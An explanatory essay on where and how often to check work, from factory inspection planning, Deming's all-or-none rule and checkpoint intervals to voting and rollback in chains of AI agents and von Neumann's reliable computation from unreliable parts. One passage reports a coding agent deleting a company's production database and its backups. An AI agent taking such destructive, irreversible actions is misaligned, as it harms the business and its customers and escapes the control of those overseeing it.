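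Rolled throughput yield is part of Six Sigma, a quality program that Motorola started in the 1980s. The program's target is 3.4 defects per million opportunities, where an opportunity is any place a defect could occur, such as a solder joint. A unit can have many opportunities, so the defect rate per unit can be much higher than the rate per opportunity. Lecture notes from Florida International University (FIU, 2012) include a product with 698 defects per million opportunities and 92 opportunities per unit, or about six defects for every 100 units.

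### Where to inspect

Suppose a factory cuts, welds and then paints steel brackets. In every 100 brackets, cutting causes five defects, welding one and painting four. An inspection costs $1 per bracket and finds every defect introduced since the last inspection. A defect costs $10 to repair right after the stage that caused it, $40 one stage later and $80 two stages later. If it reaches a customer, it costs $200.

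| Inspect after | Cost per 100 brackets |
| --- | --- |
| No stage | $2,000 |
| Cutting | $1,150 |
| Welding | $1,110 |
| Painting | $580 |
| Cutting and welding | $1,060 |
| Cutting and painting | $330 |
| Welding and painting | $450 |
| All three | $400 |

The cheapest plan skips the inspection after welding. That inspection would cost $100 and save only $30, by catching one defect a stage earlier.

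Eight plans are easy to compare, but a line with 48 stages has more than 280 trillion. *Dynamic programming* avoids calculating the cost of every plan by building the answer from the answers to smaller problems. It works here because every bracket is sound after an inspection and its repairs, so later costs depend only on where the last inspection took place.

The planner first finds the cheapest way to have sound brackets after each stage. After cutting, it costs $150. After welding, it costs $310 with one inspection, or $150 + $110 = $260 with an earlier one after cutting. After painting, it costs $580 with no earlier inspection, $150 + $180 = $330 if the previous one was after cutting, or $260 + $140 = $400 if it was after welding. Plans that let some defects reach customers all cost more than $330, so the cheapest plan is to inspect after cutting and again after painting. Trippi (1968),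 in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, treated the same calculation as a search for the shortest route through a network. For 48 stages, the calculation requires only about 1,200 costs.

The table leaves out plans that inspect only some of the brackets at a stage. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, showed that when defective units are scrapped, the cheapest plan inspects either every unit or none at each point. White (1966), in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, proved the same under certain conditions when the factory replaces defective units with good ones. The basic reason is that costs and savings grow in proportion to the number of units. Inspecting a bracket after welding costs $1 and saves 30 cents on average, however many brackets are inspected.

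Trippi applied the method to a line of 48 identical stages. Each stage ruined 2% of units and caused a repairable defect in another 5%, and a defective unit that left the factory cost $20. The table gives the cost for a batch of 1,000 units, with the inspections well placed.

| Inspections | Cost per batch |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | $19,386 |
| 1 (at the end) | $4,548 |
| 2 | $3,775 |
| 4 (cheapest) | $3,580 |
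| 8 | $3,662 |
| 10 | $3,740 |

The final inspection provides nearly all of the savings. Having too many inspections adds less cost than having too few. Twice the best number costs 2% more than the best plan, and half the best number costs 5% more. The exact positions of the inspections hardly affect the cost. Trippi tried four ways of spacing six inspections roughly evenly, and their costs differed by less than 0.1%. These results assume that inspectors never make mistakes.

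### Before costly or irreversible stages

The placement of inspections matters more when some stages are expensive. Trippi replaced a flat processing cost of 20 cents per unit at each stage with one that rose from 15 cents at the first stage to $2.50 at the last. The best number of inspections rose from 4 to 18, and they were closer together toward the end, where a ruined unit wastes the most work. Using only three inspections would have nearly doubled the total cost.

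Inspecting early can waste money too, because the factory might pay to repair a unit that a later stage then ruins. Each inspection station also costs money to set up, and a small change in that cost can abruptly change the best plan. Trippi found that the best plan for a ten-stage line dropped from ten inspections to five when the setup cost rose from $15 to $20 per batch.

Some defects can be found only before a certain stage of production. Trippi gives the example of a device that is easy to test until a worker closes its outer casing and impossible to test afterward. The factory has to inspect the device before that stage, however cheap the stage is.

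Trippi also adapts Derman's rule for the order in which an inspector should run several tests when the first unrepairable defect ends the inspection. The inspector should divide the cost of each test by the chance that it finds such a defect, and start with the lowest result. For example, if a $1 test finds a fatal defect in 10% of units and a 20-cent test finds a different one in 5%, running the 20-cent test first lowers the average cost from $1.18 to $1.15 per unit.

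### Deming's all-or-none rule

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a simpler rule for a single inspection. Let p be the share of defective units, k₁ the cost of inspecting one unit and k₂ the later cost of one missed defect. Inspecting every unit is cheapest if

p > k₁ / k₂

and inspecting none is cheapest if p is lower. In the bracket factory, a defect from welding costs $30 more to repair if it waits until after painting, so the threshold is 1/30, or 3.3%. Only 1% of brackets have a welding defect, so the rule also says to skip that inspection.

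SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives two examples from Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. A television manufacturer tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Replacing a faulty circuit in a finished set cost $30, so testing them all would save money only if more than 1% were faulty. Only 0.015% were, and the company was wasting almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 of them. A department store, by contrast, needed to check every transaction. Each check cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500, which put the threshold at 0.05%, and one transaction in a thousand was wrong, twice that rate.

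The rule covers one part at a time and assumes that the factory has replacements for defective parts. It also assumes that the factory tests the finished product, and that this test fails if and only if the part is defective. The defect rate must also be stable, or in *statistical control*, so a factory that stops routine inspection under the rule must still check some units to make sure the rate hasn't changed.

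When the defect rate is unstable, sampling can cost less than either of Deming's options. Suppose 19 of every 20 batches of circuits are perfect and the other has a defect rate of 10%. The average rate is 0.5%, below the television maker's 1% threshold, so the rule recommends no inspection. Without inspection, defects cost an average of $150 per batch of 1,000 circuits, while inspecting every circuit costs $300. If the company instead tests 50 circuits from each batch and inspects the rest only when it finds a defect, the cost falls to about $30 per batch, because a sample of 50 almost always reveals a bad batch.

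Deming wanted manufacturers to improve their processes until they no longer needed to inspect everything. Papadakis tested the rule against manufacturing cases and found that it worked, including where it called for full inspection. In several of these cases, though, the process did not improve enough over a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

### Inspectors who make mistakes

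Early models of inspection placement assumed perfect inspectors. The survey *Inspection procedures in manufacturing processes* (Genta, Galetto and Franceschini, 2020) credits Hurst with the first model, in 1973, to include both false rejects and false accepts. Hurst's model gave the cost of a given inspection plan but could not find the best plan. A year later, *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (Eppen and Hurst, 1974) used dynamic programming to find it. At each stage, a single dividing line usually separated the conditions that called for inspection from those that did not, but the paper showed that this doesn't always hold.

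Much of the later work builds on two surveys, by Raz in 1986 and by Mandroli and colleagues in 2006. The 2006 survey covers more than 100 papers and classifies them partly by whether the defect rate is constant or random and whether there is more than one type of defect. Genta and colleagues add that many factories still rely on human inspectors, whose accuracy depends on skill and falls with fatigue.

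Deming's rule is easy to adjust for these errors. If inspectors miss a share a of defective units and wrongly reject a share r of good ones, and each wrongly rejected unit costs k₃ to deal with, full inspection pays only if

p(1 − a)k₂ > k₁ + (1 − p)rk₃

With perfect inspectors, the department store spends 25 cents per transaction to save 50 cents. If the inspectors miss 20% of mistakes, they save only 40 cents. If they also reject 1% of correct transactions, each of which costs $20 to sort out, the store spends 45 cents to save 40 and would do better without them.

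In *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, Chevalier and Wein (1997) studied a Hewlett-Packard circuit board factory where false rejects were a problem. About 55% of the components that failed the first test were good. Even a fairly accurate test can produce this result. If 1% of components are defective and the test catches all of them but also rejects 1.2% of the good ones, then more than half of the rejected components are good.

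The factory tested each board's individual components, then the working board, then the finished product. Inspection costs, including repairs and defects that reached customers, were about half of the total manufacturing cost. Chevalier and Wein calculated the best combination of tests for three types of board, and each combination left out at least one test. The expected savings in inspection costs were 20%, 23% and 6.5%. Managers had been leaning toward more component testing and less testing of working boards, but the best combination left out the component test for two of the three types.

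These savings are estimates from a model. Chevalier and Wein had also hoped to calculate the best threshold for accepting or rejecting each measurement, but their data were not precise enough, even after an experiment with nearly 24,000 measurements. The factory used a simpler version for about two years. The engineers there believed this version saved a lot of money, but they could not separate its effect from that of other changes.

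### A Six Sigma target for AI workers

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) apply Motorola's target to AI. They work for Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, and argue that reliability should come from the design of the process, as in manufacturing, rather than from perfect components. Their system divides a job into small actions and gives each action to five inexpensive models. It groups the answers by meaning and picks one from the largest group. If too few models agree, it adds more models, up to 13.

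They report that a single model got 5% of actions wrong, five models got 0.11% wrong, and the full system made 3.4 errors per million actions, a 14,700-fold improvement. The theory behind these figures is the chance that at least half of n independent voters are wrong when each has an error rate of p:

P(majority wrong) = Σ (n choose i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from n/2 (rounded up) to n

The figure of 3.4 per million seems to be a calculation, not a count of actual errors. According to an appendix, the defect rates follow directly from this formula, and the paper does not report how many actions the system performed. Establishing such a low rate with 95% confidence would have taken almost 900,000 actions, even with no errors. The calculation is also wrong, since the formula gives about 1.0 per million for 13 voters, not 3.4.

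The system starts with five voters and uses all 13 only if the vote continues. The published algorithm accepts any answer with 60% of the votes, so three matching wrong answers out of five are enough. With independent errors, at least three of the five models would be wrong about 1,160 times per million. If those wrong answers match, the system never uses the other eight models. Elsewhere the paper describes adding voters after a 3–2 split and even after a 4–1 split. Adding them would be safer.

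The assumption of independent errors is an even bigger problem. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of models from different families, and higher values for repeated runs of the same model. They also give a formula for correlated errors, where ρ is the correlation:

P(majority wrong) = (1 − ρ) × P(majority wrong if independent) + ρp

With ρ = 0.08 and p = 5%, the error rate is 0.4%, or about 4,000 errors per million. This is nearly 1,200 times the reported rate, and it reduces the improvement from 14,700-fold to about 12-fold. With voting, a chain of 100 actions would still succeed 67% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a single model and 99.97% at the reported rate.

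Patel and colleagues conclude that their design could tolerate a correlation ρ of up to 0.99. This conclusion comes from an algebra mistake, in which their expression gives 1 − ρ instead of ρ. The correct limit for 13 voters is about 0.00005.

The error rate could exceed 4,000 per million, although the paper presents the formula as an upper bound. The formula assumes that the models either all share the same outcome or err independently. The same correlation of 0.08 could arise if errors often struck exactly seven of the 13 models at once. A majority could then be wrong up to 2.3% of the time, and the vote would return a wrong answer whenever those models made the same mistake. Patel and colleagues say that voting failed in their tests only when a task was ambiguous or required specialized knowledge that none of the models had. In both situations, models are likely to make the same mistake.

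## How often to check, and what rolling back costs

Factories choose inspection points stage by stage because each stage has its own defect rate. If every step in a chain of AI workers is about equally likely to fail, the only choice is the *check interval* k, the number of steps between checks. If the work passes a check, the system saves it as a checkpoint and continues. Otherwise, it rolls back to the last checkpoint and repeats all k steps. Checks cost money, but each failure wastes more work when checks are further apart.

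### Crashes and silent errors

Computer operators faced this trade-off long before AI. A job that crashed had to start again from the beginning unless the computer had saved its state along the way. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, worked out how often to save. Let s be the time that one save takes, M the average time between failures and T the time between saves. The job spends about s/T of its time on saving. A crash comes on average halfway through an interval, so crashes waste about T/2 in every M. The total loss is smallest when the two losses are equal, which gives

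T = √(2sM)

Young applied this to an IBM 360/50 whose jobs failed about every 14.7 hours and took 15 seconds to save. The best interval between saves was 21 minutes, with saving and repeating lost work each taking about 1.2% of the time.

*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) refined Young's formula for machines that fail more often. If a save takes five minutes and the machine fails once a day, Young's formula gives an interval of 120 minutes and Daly's gives 117. If it fails every 15 minutes, Young's gives 12 minutes and Daly's gives 9. Daly also showed that the time needed to restart after a crash does not affect the best interval.

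Both formulas assume that the operator knows about a failure as soon as it happens. That is reasonable for a crash, which stops the job. A *silent error*, such as a flipped bit in memory, corrupts a number but doesn't stop the job. Most mistakes by AI workers are silent too. For example, work on the invoice feature continues after the second worker picks a format that drops the cents.

A silent error can also get into the checkpoint. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, modelled a large computer that had a silent error every 8.8 hours, detected it about 18 minutes later on average, and kept its last three saved states. When a save took ten minutes, the best interval between saves was about 100 minutes, and a ten-day job had a 1 in 2,617 chance of losing every good state. When a save took one minute, the best interval fell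 below 35 minutes and the risk rose to 1 in 2. The three saved states covered a much shorter period, so an error was more likely to be older than all of them by the time it was detected.

The remedy is to verify the work just before saving it. If the verifier is perfect, this guarantees a good state to return to. Saves and checks don't have to be equally frequent, though. In one of Aupy and colleagues' examples, a save took 6 seconds and a check 100, and the best plan was one check for every three saves. Similarly, saving a version of a software project takes almost no time, so a system can save after every step, check every few steps, and after a failed check test the saved versions to find the last good one.

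### The cost of a check every k steps

Suppose a verifier checks each block of k steps and never makes a mistake. Doing the block and checking it costs k + c units, where c is the cost of a check and one step costs one unit. All k steps are right with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so a block takes (1 − ε)⁻ᵏ attempts on average. A chain of n steps has n/k blocks, and its total cost is

(n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)⁻ᵏ

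When errors are rare, the cost per step is about 1 + c/k + εk. The second term is the cost of checking and the third is the cost of repeated work. They are equal at the best interval, which is therefore

k ≈ √(c/ε)

This is Young's formula without the factor of 2, because a silent error goes undetected until the check and wastes the whole block, whereas a crash wastes half an interval on average.

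Zhao, Guo and colleagues also derived the exact optimum. With β = −ln(1 − ε), it is

k = (√(c² + 4c/β) − c) / 2

At GPT-6 Astra's step error rate of 4.9%, the exact optimal interval between checks is about 4, 7 and 12 steps for checks that cost 1, 4 and 16 units. The square-root rule gives 4.5, 9 and 18 steps, so it spaces high-cost checks too far apart when errors are this common. The table applies the cost formula to a chain of 16 steps.

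| Check interval | Total cost, c = 1 | Total cost, c = 4 | Total cost, c = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 34 | 84 | 286 |
| 2 steps | 27 | 53 | 159 |
| 4 steps | 24 | 39 | 98 |
| 8 steps | 27 | 36 | 72 |
| 16 steps | 38 | 45 | 71 |

A moderately wrong checking interval does little harm. With c = 1, checking twice or half as often as the optimum raises the cost by about 10%. But checking every step is a serious mistake when checks are expensive.

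### The checkpoint trial

Zhao, Guo and colleagues compared these predictions with chains of 16 arithmetic steps. Of the intervals they tested, the cheapest were 4, 8 and 16 steps for the three prices, as the formula had predicted. Neither 7 nor 12 divides 16 evenly. The match at the highest price is weak evidence, because the predicted costs of the 8-step and 16-step intervals differ by less than 1%.

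They then used one set of chains to choose a policy, which was to check every four steps, and tested it on 100 new chains. Each check counted as 0.874 units of work, the amount measured for having the model check a single step. One of the 100 chains failed, and the average work per chain was 25.2 units, exactly as forecast. The unchecked chains described earlier, a separate set, took 16 units each and succeeded 51% of the time. Checking therefore took about 58% more work and raised the success rate to 99%.

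The simple formula gives a cost of 23.8 units, slightly below the measured range of 24.1 to 26.4. Error rates varied sharply between steps, which may explain the gap, because a block with a hard step needs many more retries than the average error rate would predict. The formula also predicts no failures because it assumes a perfect verifier and unlimited retries. The one failed chain must therefore have a cause that the formula leaves out, such as a limit on retries.

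The bigger caveat is that a program did the checking instead of a model. It combined the four arithmetic steps into one equation and calculated the right answer, and the trial charged for this as if a model had done it. The trial is therefore good evidence for the rollback calculations, but provides little evidence of how well a model would check four steps at once. In most real work, a program that could calculate the right answer would make the worker unnecessary.

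### Checks that grow with the work

The square-root rule applies only when a check takes the same time however many steps it covers. A full test suite meets this condition because it takes as long to run after one change as after ten. A reviewer who reads every change needs more time for each added step. When checking time is proportional to the number of steps, longer blocks waste more work without reducing the total time spent checking, so the best interval is one step.

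An imperfect verifier lowers the chance of success, but it doesn't necessarily make frequent checks the better choice. In the earlier chain of 100 steps, the step error rate was 5%, and the verifier accepted 10% of wrong work and rejected 5% of right work. Checking every step gave a 58% chance of success and took about 2.1 units per step. If the verifier is equally accurate on blocks of five steps, and a check still takes 0.874 units, checking every five steps gives a 55% chance and takes about 1.6 units per step.

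Quick checks can also be combined with perfect ones. Zhao, Guo and colleagues give an example with a step error rate of 5%, a perfect check that costs 2 units per block, and a quick check of single steps that costs 0.2 units and accepts 1% of wrong results. With only the perfect check, the best interval is about five steps, and the total cost is 1.81 units per step. Running two quick checks on every step instead costs 1.63 units per step but leaves a small chance of error. Running one quick check on every step and a perfect check every 51 steps costs 1.41 units per step and leaves no errors. The quick checks catch most errors when there is little work to redo, so the perfect check rarely forces a rollback.

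### Fixed schedules and well-timed reviews

A fixed interval between checks is best only if errors are equally likely at every step. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared checks every 3, 5 or 7 steps with checks triggered by learned warning signs. The fixed schedules cost substantially more per task on both benchmarks tested. They were also clearly less accurate on WebArena, a set of fairly short web tasks, but on OSWorld's longer tasks the best fixed schedule was about as accurate as the triggered checks.

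Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, tried a similar idea on simulated science experiments. A reviewing model checked the agent's progress every four to eight steps, sooner if the last review had raised concerns, and whenever the agent asked. With DeepSeek-V3, the agent completed 76.75% of tasks, compared with 69.00% on a fixed schedule that used slightly more reviews. But when the agent could not ask for reviews, it completed 74.5% of tasks on the fixed schedule and 72.3% on the adaptive one. The experiment therefore leaves the benefit of adaptive timing uncertain.

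The same experiment gives clearer evidence about what to keep after a rollback. Before returning to an earlier state, the system wrote notes on why the attempt had failed and what the agent had learned about its surroundings. The success rate was 76.75% with both rollback and notes, 69.4% with rollback alone, and 70.5% with notes alone. Cheng and colleagues had found that a wrong draft in the context misleads the next attempt. A short diagnosis seems safer to keep, particularly since these notes leave out the abandoned attempt's claims about the current state.

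### Catching an error before it changes form

A long interval between checks can also make an error harder to find. Singh and Pawar (2026) tested this in *The Hallucination Snowball* with a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. The first agent copied figures from company filings, the second calculated ratios and changes, the third wrote the text, and the fourth reviewed it without seeing the filings. They planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's output across 140 questions and used a program to compare figures with reference values.

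| When the program checked | Planted errors that survived | Reports free of planted errors | Rated quality (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| After the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| At every handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the end check. It flagged errors after the last agent had finished, and the system had no way to send the report back for correction, whereas the checks at handoffs gave the next agent a corrected figure. An end check with rollback might have done much better than 58.4%.

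But errors became harder to find further along the chain. In a separate experiment without corrections, the program could detect 91.9% of planted errors in the first agent's output and 67.1% in the last agent's. The detection rate for GPT-4o, which judged plausibility without the filings, fell from 72.0% to 50.9%. A checker can easily compare a wrong cost figure with a filing, but once the second agent has turned that figure into a growth rate, the checker has to work backward to find the mistake.

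Singh and Pawar probably exaggerate this decline when they advise spending little on the last handoff. Their checks caught 75.4% of all planted errors at the first handoff, 51.7% at the second and 10.7% at the third. But only 24.6% of the errors remained by the third handoff. If every error flagged there was one of these, the third check caught about 43% of them.

The fall in rated quality is also hard to interpret. In about a third of the cases that the checks caught, an agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one, which left a gap. The rating measured internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false number could score higher than an accurate one with a gap. The scores also seem noisy. Reports with an end check scored 0.28 points higher than those with no check, even though the end check could not change them. That difference is larger than the 0.23 points between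 no check and a check at every handoff.

### Rationing checks

When a company cannot check every case, the obvious choice is to check those on which its workers disagree. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated when this is the right choice. In their model, nine workers vote yes or no, and each is normally wrong 20% of the time. In one case out of ten, a shared fault, such as the same misleading document, makes their error rate much higher. The verifier is wrong 2% of the time.

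If the shared fault raises the workers' error rate to 80%, the majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases. Checking the votes that split 6–3 or closer, about a quarter of the total, reduces this to 7.93%, compared with 9.06% when the same number of cases is checked at random.

If the shared fault raises the error rate to 90%, checking close votes becomes less effective than checking at random, leaving 9.98% of answers wrong compared with 9.41%. The fault often misleads all the workers into giving the same wrong answer, so unanimous answers are wrong 24% of the time. The best policy is to check unanimous cases first, which leaves 6.73% of answers wrong.

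A check is most useful where it removes the most expected error, and how much it removes also depends on the verifier. In the model, workers are wrong 80% of the time when they share a fault. If the verifier is always wrong when the workers share a fault, checking every case gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than no checks. These are exact calculations for an invented setting, not results from real agents. To learn whether its own workers and verifier fail together like this, a company would have to check a random sample of its cases, including those where the workers all agree.

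### Actions that cannot be undone

The rollback formula assumes that a failed block only has to be redone. Suppose a block of the invoice feature has four steps, each with a 4.9% error rate, and one of them emails a sample file to customers. The check will reject about 18% of attempts at that block. If the emails go out immediately, customers will already have the ones from the rejected attempt, and the retry will send another set.

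*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup can meet the first condition, but if customers have already seen a leaked price list, restoring the backup doesn't undo the leak.

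Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes and put 115 in the least reversible one. Those 115 are more than half of the 203 tools that do more than read information. The labels are drafts, and when one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, only half of the new ratings matched the originals. Nearly all the others were more severe.

Undoing even a reversible change can disrupt work other people have done since. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file to its earlier state also erased a colleague's later edits. Merging the versions preserved those edits when they were in a separate paragraph, but overlapping edits stayed unresolved until someone chose between them.

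Some actions can be remedied but not fully reversed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and paying a fee to cancel a ticket. It classes a settled payment, or the deletion of unique data without a backup, as irreversible. Restarting an agent can make matters worse by repeating such actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run over long periods, lists duplicated actions as a known failure and found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

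A checkpoint protects a chain only if the workers cannot delete it. In April 2026, a coding agent in the Cursor editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the same command deleted the backups stored with the database, and the outage lasted 30 hours. The data was eventually recovered, according to Techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* (2026).

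The check has to come before any irreversible step, whatever interval the formula gives. *Cordon* (2026) proposes holding back messages, payments and other outside effects until the system has checked the work behind them, while allowing local changes that it can roll back. The invoice system could write the emails at once but send them only after the whole block has passed its check.

Another option is to have a person approve each risky action, but this can interrupt runs often. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary agent runs under a rule that required approval before actions in the three least reversible classes. The rule would have interrupted the runs 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Requiring approval before every change would have interrupted them 1,895 times, so classifying the actions did not reduce the number of interruptions.

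## Reliable computation from unreliable components

The calculations for retries and rollback assume that some parts never fail, such as the program that counts attempts and the disk that holds the last checkpoint. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked what a machine can do when every part sometimes fails, including the parts that correct errors. The work began as five lectures at the California Institute of Technology and appeared in print in 1956.

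The machines in these lectures consist of *gates*. A gate reads a few bits and produces one bit. It produces the wrong bit with probability ε, independently of the other gates.

### Why one vote at the end is not enough

Suppose the twenty workers on the invoice feature pass along one yes-or-no fact, whether prices include cents, and each worker reverses it 5% of the time. After s workers, the fact is right with probability

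½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ

Von Neumann derived the same formula for a simple memory that repeatedly copies one bit. For twenty workers, it gives a 56% chance that the final answer is correct. This is higher than the 36% chance that no worker reverses the fact, because a second reversal undoes the first. As the chain grows, the probability of a correct answer approaches 50%, where the final answer no longer depends on the original fact.

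The company could run three such chains and have one more worker report the majority. If that worker also errs 5% of the time, the result is right 58% of the time. Each chain loses most of the information before the vote, and the vote can't recover it. Even with perfect inputs, the last worker would be wrong 5% of the time.

A machine built from unreliable components therefore has to correct errors as it computes. Gács (1986) notes that information stored anywhere in such a computation decays, so the machine must actively maintain it.

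### The threshold for a vote of three

Suppose a gate takes the majority of three bits, each wrong with probability x, independently of the others. At least two of them are wrong with probability 3x²(1 − x) + x³, which equals 3x² − 2x³. The gate then reverses its own output with probability ε, so the output is wrong with probability

f(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³)

If the machine votes repeatedly, each round's output becomes the next round's input. In the table, the initial bits are wrong 20% of the time.

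| Round of voting | Error when ε = 5% | Error when ε = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 14.4% | 26.2% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 35.4% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 37.2% |
| Long run | 5.9% | 50% |

The error rate stops changing when f(x) = x. One solution is always x = ½, where the bits are random. Dividing it out leaves a quadratic equation with the solutions

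x = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)))

If ε is below 1/6, any error rate under 50% settles at the lower solution, which is about ε + 3ε² when ε is small. If ε is 1/6 or more, no error rate below 50% is stable, and each vote makes the bits less reliable.

Gates with a failure rate just under the threshold still leave a large error. The error settles at about 11% when gates fail 8% of the time, and at 38% when they fail 16% of the time.

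### From voting to computing

A vote can remove errors because its three inputs are supposed to agree. In a step that computes something new, the inputs carry different information, and an error in any of them can make the output wrong. If each of three inputs is wrong with probability x, and the component itself fails with probability ε, the output can be wrong with probability up to ε + 3x. The machine therefore has to alternate between computing and correcting errors.

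Von Neumann proved that this works for any computation if gates fail less than 0.73% of the time. With a failure rate of 0.41%, for example, the final answer is wrong at most about 2% of the time. Later constructions keep the alternation, including those in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) for components with more than two possible values.

The proof uses three separate copies of everything that leads up to a vote, because copies that share a part can share its errors. Each additional layer of computing therefore triples the number of gates. A calculation 160 layers deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many gates as it would without the copies, a number von Neumann compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

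His more practical design uses a *bundle* of lines for each bit, and gates in the next layer share those lines. In the invoice chain, a bundle could be several workers at each step, who each read all the answers from the previous step and report the majority. The table gives the results for twenty steps, assuming every worker errs 5% of the time.

| Arrangement | Workers | Final answer right |
| --- | --- | --- |
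| One chain | 20 | 56% |
| Three chains and one vote at the end | 61 | 58% |
| Three workers per step | 58 | 84% |
| Nine workers per step | 172 | 95% |
| Separate copies for every vote of three | 1.7 billion | 94% |

Three workers per step require slightly less work than three chains with a final vote, but they are much more accurate because they correct errors at every step. Their majority switches to the wrong answer only if at least two err at the same step, which happens in 0.7% of steps. With nine workers, at least five have to err together, which happens about once in 30,000 steps. Nearly all of the remaining 5% error rate comes from the single worker at the end. If a program counted nine final answers instead, the result would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

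Von Neumann's gates could read only two bits each, so they could not take the majority of a whole bundle of lines. After each operation, his design shuffled the lines and combined them in small groups, which pushed the bundle back toward agreement. The shuffling kept errors with a common origin out of the same group. A bundle counted as a 1 if at least 93% of its lines were on, as a 0 if at most 7% were, and as a malfunction otherwise.

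This design tolerates gates that fail up to about 1% of the time, but the bundles have to be large. If each gate fails 0.5% of the time, an operation malfunctions about 3% of the time with 1,000 lines per bundle, and about three times in ten billion with 10,000. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 lines per bundle to run for eight hours between errors. With 17,500 lines, it would be 1,600 times more reliable. Von Neumann considered this impractical with the technology of the time.

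### How much redundancy a computation needs

The chance that a bundle malfunctions falls roughly exponentially as the bundle gets wider. If a computation has ten times as many operations, each operation must be a tenth as likely to fail, which requires adding only a fixed number of lines to each bundle. Bundle width therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of operations. A chain with independent checks follows the same rule, since a chain ten times as long needs about one more check per step.

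Von Neumann argued only informally that logarithmic redundancy is enough. *Upper Bound on the Redundancy of Self-correcting Arrangements of Unreliable Functional Elements* (Dobrushin and Ortyukov, 1977) proved that any function that takes L perfect gates needs at most on the order of L log L unreliable ones.

Some functions do need that many. The standard example is parity, which indicates whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. Dobrushin and Ortyukov (1977) gave a proof for parity in *Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Self-correcting Arrangements of Unreliable Functional Elements*. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) found two questionable steps in it and published a correct proof in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*.

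The proof works because misreading any single input bit reverses the answer. Suppose each wire that carries an input bit fails 1% of the time. If three wires carry each of a million bits, on average all three wires fail for one of the bits, and the answer is little better than a coin toss. A fourth wire per bit reduces the chance of losing any bit this way to about 1%. A trillion bits need at least seven wires each for the same chance. The number of wires per bit has to grow with the logarithm of the number of bits.

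*Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates* (Gács and Gál, 1994) extended the result to other functions. A function's sensitivity, s, is the largest number of bits in any single input that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Computing the function reliably with noisy gates takes at least on the order of s log s gates.

The logarithmic increase in the number of gates is only a worst case. *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (Pippenger, 1985) showed that for almost all functions of bits, using unreliable gates increases the number needed by no more than a constant factor. That has limited practical use, because almost all functions of 100 bits need around 10²⁸ gates even when no gate fails. But the result also covers many specific functions, so the logarithmic increase is not inevitable for a computation that people want to run.

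Error correction takes time as well as extra components. Hajek and Weller (1991) calculated in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* that, when gates fail once in a thousand uses, a computation can be reliable if about 31% of its layers correct errors. The highest minimum proven at the time was only 0.2%.

### How unreliable the parts can be

The limit of 1/6 comes from one way of correcting errors, but Hajek and Weller proved that it holds for all *formulas* made of three-input gates. Formulas are circuits where each gate sends its output to only one other gate. If the gates fail with probability 1/6 or more, no formula can reliably compute functions of many bits. Below 1/6, every function has a formula that reliably computes it. "Reliably" means only that the answer is right more than half the time by a fixed margin.

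Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact threshold for gates with any odd number of inputs k:

β = ½ − 2ᵏ⁻² / (k × (k − 1 choose (k − 1)/2))

This gives thresholds of 16.7% for gates with three inputs, 23.3% for five and 27.1% for seven. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) reports a threshold of 8.9% for gates with two inputs.

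The guarantee for ε below 1/6 (about 16.7%) requires every gate to fail with probability exactly ε. Hajek and Weller call such gates "reliably unreliable". If ε is only an upper limit and some gates fail less often, reliable computation with three-input gates has been proven only for ε up to about 8.4%.

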